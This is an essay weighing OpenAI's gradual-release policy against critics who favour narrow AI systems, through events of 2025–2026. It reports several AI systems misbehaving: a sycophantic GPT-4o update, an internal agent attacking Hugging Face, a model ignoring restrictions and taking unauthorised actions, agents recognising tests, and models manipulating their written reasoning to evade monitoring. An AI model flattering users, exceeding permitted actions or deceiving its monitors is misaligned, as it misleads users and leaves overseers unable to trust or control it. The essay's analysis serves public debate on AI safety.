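In its main statements on the policy, OpenAI has not claimed that general models are easier to release step by step than narrow ones. It came closest when it announced its first API in June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). The API let customers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI noted that most AI systems were designed for one use, but that customers could try this one on virtually any task in English. It expected surprising applications, both good and bad, and said it could not anticipate them all. Because the model stayed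 on its own computers, OpenAI could start with a small group of approved customers, widen access over time, and cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment.

Combining these points gives an argument that OpenAI did not make itself. A company with a single general model learns from its use in many fields. If lawyers discover that the model invents references, the company can correct the fault for doctors and students as well. The makers of fifty narrow systems would each see only the failures in their own field and would have to fix them separately.

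The argument has some force, but OpenAI can control access because the model runs on its computers, and the maker of a narrow system such as an X-ray reader could do the same. In 2020, OpenAI compared the safety of offering an API with that of publishing the model for anyone to download. A fault in a shared model also reaches as many users as a correction does. General models need this kind of monitoring partly because they can be used for things, such as writing propaganda, that an X-ray reader can't do.

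OpenAI conceded much of this at the time. When it reviewed a customer's application, it asked how open-ended the product was, because products that let people generate any text they liked were "especially susceptible to misuse". It listed limits on topic among the restrictions that could make a product safer. For its users, a general model restricted to one topic is much closer to a narrow system. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also said that if a future model is too risky to release, it may keep the model back and release tools or technologies that the model has developed. Some of those tools could well be narrow.

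The remaining argument is that anyone who is going to build AGI will learn more by practising on weak general models than on systems that only read X-rays, because those systems never have to interpret a vague request or decide how far their instructions go. This is a good reason to build AGI gradually instead of all at once, but it favours AGI over narrow systems only if somebody is going to build AGI anyway. OpenAI defends that assumption separately.

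### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* extended the case for gradual change to superintelligence. The "singularity" is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to foresee. Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and predicted that living through it would be "impressive but manageable". People are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, he said, and soon ask when it will write a novel. He thought progress was one smooth curve, though it looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back.

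He also proposed solving the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want in the long term. His example of failed alignment was the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling against their longer-term wishes. Once alignment is solved, he said, the world should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country have too much of it. Society would make mistakes, adapt, and give users a lot of freedom within broad bounds it sets.

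Mowshowitz complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the plan for alignment amounts to "solve alignment", and that its two steps conflict. He asked how much freedom each user has if every system acts on what people collectively want. Altman can fairly answer that laws also set limits for everyone and leave people free within them. But he left the limits for society to discuss, and did not say how a company would know it had solved alignment.

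OpenAI releases its current systems widely to learn how to align them, while Altman wants alignment solved before superintelligence is widely released. A company can do both if it can tell when superintelligence begins. Gradual progress makes this harder because there is no obvious threshold, so a company could keep releasing slightly stronger models past the point where Altman's plan would have it wait.

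Altman's dated forecasts have done well so far. He wrote that 2025 had already brought agents capable of "real cognitive work", which was more a report than a prediction. Programmers' heavy use of such agents since then supports this. For 2026, he expected systems that could "figure out novel insights". That happened by May at the latest, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. For 2027, he forecast that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive. That forecast is not due yet, and its wording makes it hard to get wrong, because factory robots have welded cars for decades. He presumably meant robots that can handle a variety of tasks, since he goes on to discuss humanoid ones.

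The forecast that the singularity will be gentle is harder to check. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agent that attacked Hugging Face was still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut it down. It is hard to say what would refute Altman's view, since almost any new ability can count as another sign of a gradual singularity. But he ended the 2025 essay hoping that the world would scale "uneventfully" through superintelligence, and that was already in doubt by the time of the podcast.

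### The policy in practice

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had no specific test for flattery before the release. It said it had gone ahead because test scores and early users' reactions were good, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

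The episode supports the policy in one respect, because OpenAI could withdraw the update, which it could not have done with a model people had downloaded. But the testers had noticed something before the public did, so OpenAI could have learned the same lesson without releasing the update. The episode also shows that a release is hardly gradual when the product is this popular. Altman wrote about six weeks later that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" could do a great deal of harm.

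OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers a better example for the company's case. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI was right to begin with few users and close monitoring, and it reasonably concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised both the pause and the openness about it, but objected that better monitoring does not remove a model's tendency to ignore restrictions. The case also supports a more cautious policy than the one OpenAI defended in 2023, because the company learned all this from its own staff's use of the model, before offering it to the public.

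The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test too, and a policy about releases does little to prevent accidents before release. OpenAI drew that conclusion in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring to more of the training process. It also had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

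Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He could point to the condition in the 2023 post, but although Soares had asked him to spell it out, the published version only specified that the plans in question were those "around continuous deployment". Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. A laboratory that stops alone risks losing its lead, which is the difficulty Alexander saw in saving a lead for later. OpenAI released Astra sixteen days after the announcement, a much shorter wait than Alexander had in mind.

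OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. Condon reports that the agents do not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. But the incidents happened in the summer, so the public learned of them weeks or months later, and other institutions cannot adapt to a problem until they know about it.

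Three days after the pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes her as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mowshowitz had asked in 2025 for experience to be used in this way, and the delay counts against the suspicion that OpenAI would release whatever it built.

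On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had lasted four weeks at most. Under the condition OpenAI had set, the safeguards were good enough once OpenAI itself was confident in them. In 2023 OpenAI had written that independent review might at some point be important before it started to train future systems.

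## The case for narrow systems, and OpenAI's answers

Two groups of critics want OpenAI to stop trying to build AGI, for largely different reasons. One thinks AGI is too vague to be an engineering goal. The other thinks companies may well build it, and that people would then lose control of it.

### A system with no specification

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile P. Torres objected to general systems on engineering grounds in a 2024 paper that Jaiswal (2025) summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers normally specify what a product is for, the conditions it will work in and how well it must perform, then test the product against that specification. A company that offers one system for every task has no such specification, so nobody can "design appropriate tests" to establish what people should and should not use it for. Gebru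 and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

Suppose a company makes a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its specification might cover only adults, front views and five models of X-ray machine, with a radiologist checking every positive result. Testers could collect 5,000 such X-rays from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and require the program to catch 95% of the cases and clear 80% of the healthy patients. They could also measure these rates separately for each age group and each machine. If the program did badly on one machine, the company could remove that machine from the specification.

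Now suppose the hospital wants to test a general assistant. In one morning, a nurse asks it to convert a dose from milligrams to millilitres, a patient asks whether a headache can wait until Monday, and another patient's son asks for a letter to an insurer. The testers could write 5,000 questions, but they could not know whether these were a fair sample of what people will ask, and doctors would disagree about many of the answers. A score of 95% on those questions would not show how often the assistant will be wrong next month.

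The hospital can still pick one use, write a specification for it, and test the general model against that specification, as it would test the X-ray program. OpenAI conceded in 2020 that limits on topic make a product safer. Hospitals also employ doctors, who have no complete specification either. Medical schools examine them on a sample of cases and then supervise them. But examiners know how people tend to fail, and they don't worry that someone who can diagnose a rare disease will invent a patient's words. AI models' abilities are more uneven, so a good result on one sample of cases is weaker evidence of how a model will do on the next. The objection is therefore strong against a model sold for any purpose, but much weaker against a general model used for a defined job.

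Gebru described an actual case of invented words in an interview that the AI Now Institute published in 2026. Doctors have used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to transcribe notes on patients. Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody said, and it once turned a remark about a necklace into a claim that a man had killed people with a knife. Gebru said that older speech recognisers made mistakes but did not invent text. She blamed the "one giant model" approach, since Whisper both transcribes and translates many languages.

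The example doesn't quite fit her argument. Whisper has a fairly well-defined task, transcribing speech, and the fault probably has more to do with how it generates text than with a missing specification. The example does show why a specification is useful, since anyone who still has the recording can see that the transcript is wrong. With a chatbot's advice, it is often hard to say what the right output would have been.

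### Testing for threats instead of uses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, suggests a reply, though OpenAI did not write it as one. Nobody can list everything people will do with a general model, but OpenAI lists some of the worst possibilities by type, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Testers measure how capable a model is in each category, and OpenAI commits to stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability. Carmakers similarly crash-test a car without knowing where its owner will drive.

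This answers part of the objection, because a tester can check whether a model can break into a computer without knowing who will use the model or why. But the method is aimed at disasters and does little to catch errors such as a wrong dose. It also covers only threats somebody has thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery when it released its sycophantic update in 2025.

Testing by threat also needs a clear result. OpenAI did not have one in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out the framework's most dangerous rating, "Critical", for one model's cyberattack abilities. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) added, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had just dismantled the team that judged whether models had reached such levels. Bilge writes for ControlAI, a campaign group, and OpenAI may have moved the work elsewhere. Still, such testing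 reassures outsiders only if they know who does it and what happens when a model fails.

### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) extended the objection from products to the whole field. They describe six traps for researchers and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. People use the term as if they agreed on its meaning ("illusion of consensus"), make claims too vague for any experiment to refute ("supercharging bad science"), and treat choices about what society should value as purely technical ("presuming value-neutrality"). In the "goal lottery", luck or money decides which goals researchers adopt; one example they give is OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value. "Generality debt" builds up when developers point to a tool's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for. "Normalized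 exclusion" keeps many communities and academic disciplines out of the decisions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing several goals and approaches instead of one, and having a wider range of people choose them.

Generality debt is the trap that bears most directly on OpenAI's case. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever counted it in AGI's favour that nobody could predict its uses. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see working out those uses as a job that somebody still has to do. Both descriptions can be true. In the hospital example, the hospital does that job by writing the test plan that the maker did not.

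The other traps apply to OpenAI to varying degrees. Its changes of wording since 2018 are good evidence for the illusion of consensus. The charge of bad science is weaker against the geometry proof of May 2026, which mathematicians could check without agreeing on what AGI means. A field with many goals has room for one laboratory that pursues AGI, but that goal takes up a lot of computing power, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would like to see spread more evenly. They admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps, though they doubt that the term can be separated from its hype. The linguist Emily Bender was blunter about one new definition on her podcast with Hanna in December 2025, saying it seemed to "paper over" the problem that AGI has no scope.

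Gebru's alternative is a federation of small organisations such as Te Hiku Media (Māori), Lesan (Ethiopian languages) and Ghana NLP (Ghanaian languages), which would share data and offer customers a single interface. Customers would get breadth, and each system would still have a task that someone can test, much as in the "societies" of small models that Belova and colleagues propose. Gebru also said that when Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, some investors told small language companies to close. OpenAI argues that rare tasks go unserved because nobody will pay for a narrow system. Gebru's account is anecdotal, but it suggests that the announcement of a general system may be part of the reason nobody will pay.

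Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, through transhumanism and related ideologies such as longtermism. Even if their history is right, it does not show whether AGI would be safe or useful. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) cautions that critics like them risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are.

### Autonomy, generality and capability

Other critics expect AGI to work and to cause human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, holds this view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues on its behalf that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that with present methods these would very probably be the wrong goals. Gebru and Torres, who also criticize the pursuit of AGI, think that talk of extinction lets companies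 pose as humanity's protectors while selling unsafe products.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is more exact about which systems to avoid. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) denies that AGI is inevitable and proposes ways to prevent it. He thinks the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and high capability. AlphaFold is extremely capable, but it works only on proteins and takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. A chatbot can discuss anything, but it responds only when prompted and leaves people to act on the answer. A system with all three properties could pursue an aim across many fields, detect attempts to stop it, and get around them.

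OpenAI set out to build the combination of three properties that Aguirre wants to prohibit. Its 2018 definition of AGI includes all three, since it describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work.

According to Aguirre, giving up generality is only one way to stay safe, and it may not always be enough. A narrow system that designed pathogens would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. There is also no clear point at which a system becomes general. Pachocki wrote in his September 2026 essay "An Alien Mind", quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, that AI does not have to match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". Autonomy is also easy to add later. Developers turned chatbots into agents largely by giving them tools and letting them keep working.

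Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a system called "Scientist AI" that would be general but not autonomous. One part would form theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. If a doctor asked whether a new drug damages the kidneys, the system would estimate the chance and explain its reasons, but it would have no goal that depended on what the doctor did next. It could also screen the actions of other AI systems and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

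Bengio's system would be general without being an agent, so it would give people who fear AGI an alternative to narrow systems. It might provide many of the scientific benefits that OpenAI promises, though it would not run a shop for months on its own. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and having another program carry out the answers.

Bengio also has doubts about testing, but they differ from Gebru and Torres's, and a better specification would not resolve them. In the journal Science, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio warned that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. A capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a fully realistic test of whether it would escape would give it a chance to escape.

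### If every developer reasons the same way

OpenAI's oldest answers to such fears are that nobody can stop AGI and that careful developers therefore need to be at the front. In February 2023 it said that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained why more fully that May, in a statement covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They expected superintelligence to make the world much better. They also thought that preventing it would be risky and difficult, because it was getting cheaper to build and more developers were working on it. Stopping it, they said, might take something like worldwide surveillance.

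The word "forever" makes the claim easier to defend than it should be, because many of the critics would be satisfied with a ban that lasted until people knew how to control such systems. OpenAI's own staff have also shown that the direction of progress is partly a choice. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematical research in particular, but gives priority to automating AI research. Mowshowitz, who would prefer that OpenAI prioritize mathematics, reasonably took this as an admission that laboratories can choose which abilities to develop.

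The Charter's argument for being at the frontier, that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, has some support. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mattered because its models were important. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined its nonprofit board in September because he thought the company could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". But Christiano (2026) also wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. His decision is a stronger reason for careful people to work where the strongest models are than for any company to make the models stronger. Brockman once put the mission in similar terms, saying "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

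Both answers are less convincing when every laboratory gives them. Three laboratories might all think AGI too dangerous to rush, yet race because each expects the other two to go ahead and trusts itself more than its rivals. Each could then point to the other two as proof that stopping was impossible. All three might be sincere, but they cannot all be the most careful, and each laboratory that joins the race makes the others hurry.

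How easily the laboratories could stop racing depends on what each wants most. If each would rather race even when the others have stopped, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to stop won't hold without enforcement. If each would gladly stop once it was sure the others would too, they are in a stag hunt, and reliable information about rivals might be enough. OpenAI now talks as if it were in a stag hunt. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for international standards, common measurements and incident reports, all of which would help laboratories trust one another.

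Developers who are behind may disagree. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us"), argues that slowing down would mean never catching up, and that audits and mandatory standards would legally entrench the leaders' position. If many developers agree, an agreement will need enforcement as well as information. What people want, rather than the technology itself, would then make AGI very hard to stop.

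Pachocki's newer reason to keep going is that people need strong AI to defend themselves against other strong AI. According to the commentary, anyone who says both that they must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can act only on the first. This is too harsh on OpenAI, which did pause, but the pressure to keep going is real. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, writes that on the day Pachocki called for a slowdown, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. The defensive argument also supports building systems that are good at computer security more than it supports building AGI, although the best of those systems may have to start from general models.

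### General AI in many hands

In April 2026 Altman argued that putting general AI in everyone's hands would stop a few companies from holding all the power, an answer that relies less on safety research. In June, he and Pachocki added that spreading power is also safer because more of the world can then help build defences. For example, a hospital with its own strong model could look for security flaws in its software before an attacker found them.

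The weak point is that access to a system is different from control over it. People who use ChatGPT depend on a company that can change the model, raise its price or cut them off. OpenAI presented this control as a safety advantage in 2020 and used it to withdraw the flattering update, but it also gives the company power over everyone who relies on the model. Altman said that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI itself decided when to stop and resume training.

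Altman defended OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power as a way to make AI cheap for everyone. Prices may well fall as a result, but production remains concentrated in a few companies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that even top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power that many companies use.

The argument also holds only if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, because otherwise there would be nothing to monopolise. However, narrow systems can concentrate power too. Gebru's own field, computer vision, has produced face recognition and other surveillance tools, which can give a government a great deal of power.

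### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman moved closer to the second group of critics. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. They also said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built.

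The proposal also revises Altman's 2025 plan, which was to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He and Brockman now think alignment might not be enough. Even with perfectly aligned AI, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

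The limits would apply to how capable systems become, not to how many kinds of work they do. OpenAI would still build general systems and agents, so it proposes to restrain only one of the three dangerous properties Aguirre identifies. This would not answer Gebru and Torres's objection, because a general assistant held at its present level of capability would be no easier to test.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". A limit that can change may still hold while it is in place, as a speed limit does, but laboratories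 would need to know what it is.

The measure OpenAI has in mind is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before it learns to carry out tasks. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if guessing among four equally likely words. In general, perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, where *L*, the loss, is the average of −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that laboratories agreed not to go below. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged the figures help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

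Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable because it does not account for the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. He also thought laboratories could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

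In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that reasoning models anyone can download still improved over time when perplexity was held fixed, at 52% of the speed of the best downloadable ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a fixed limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

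Kaplan's last point may be the most troubling for OpenAI. Reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks, so if only perplexity were limited, laboratories could still compete to build more persistent agents. That would increase the autonomy that Aguirre and Bengio fear most.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That threshold may be close. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, was becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and stronger models can work out more without writing anything down.
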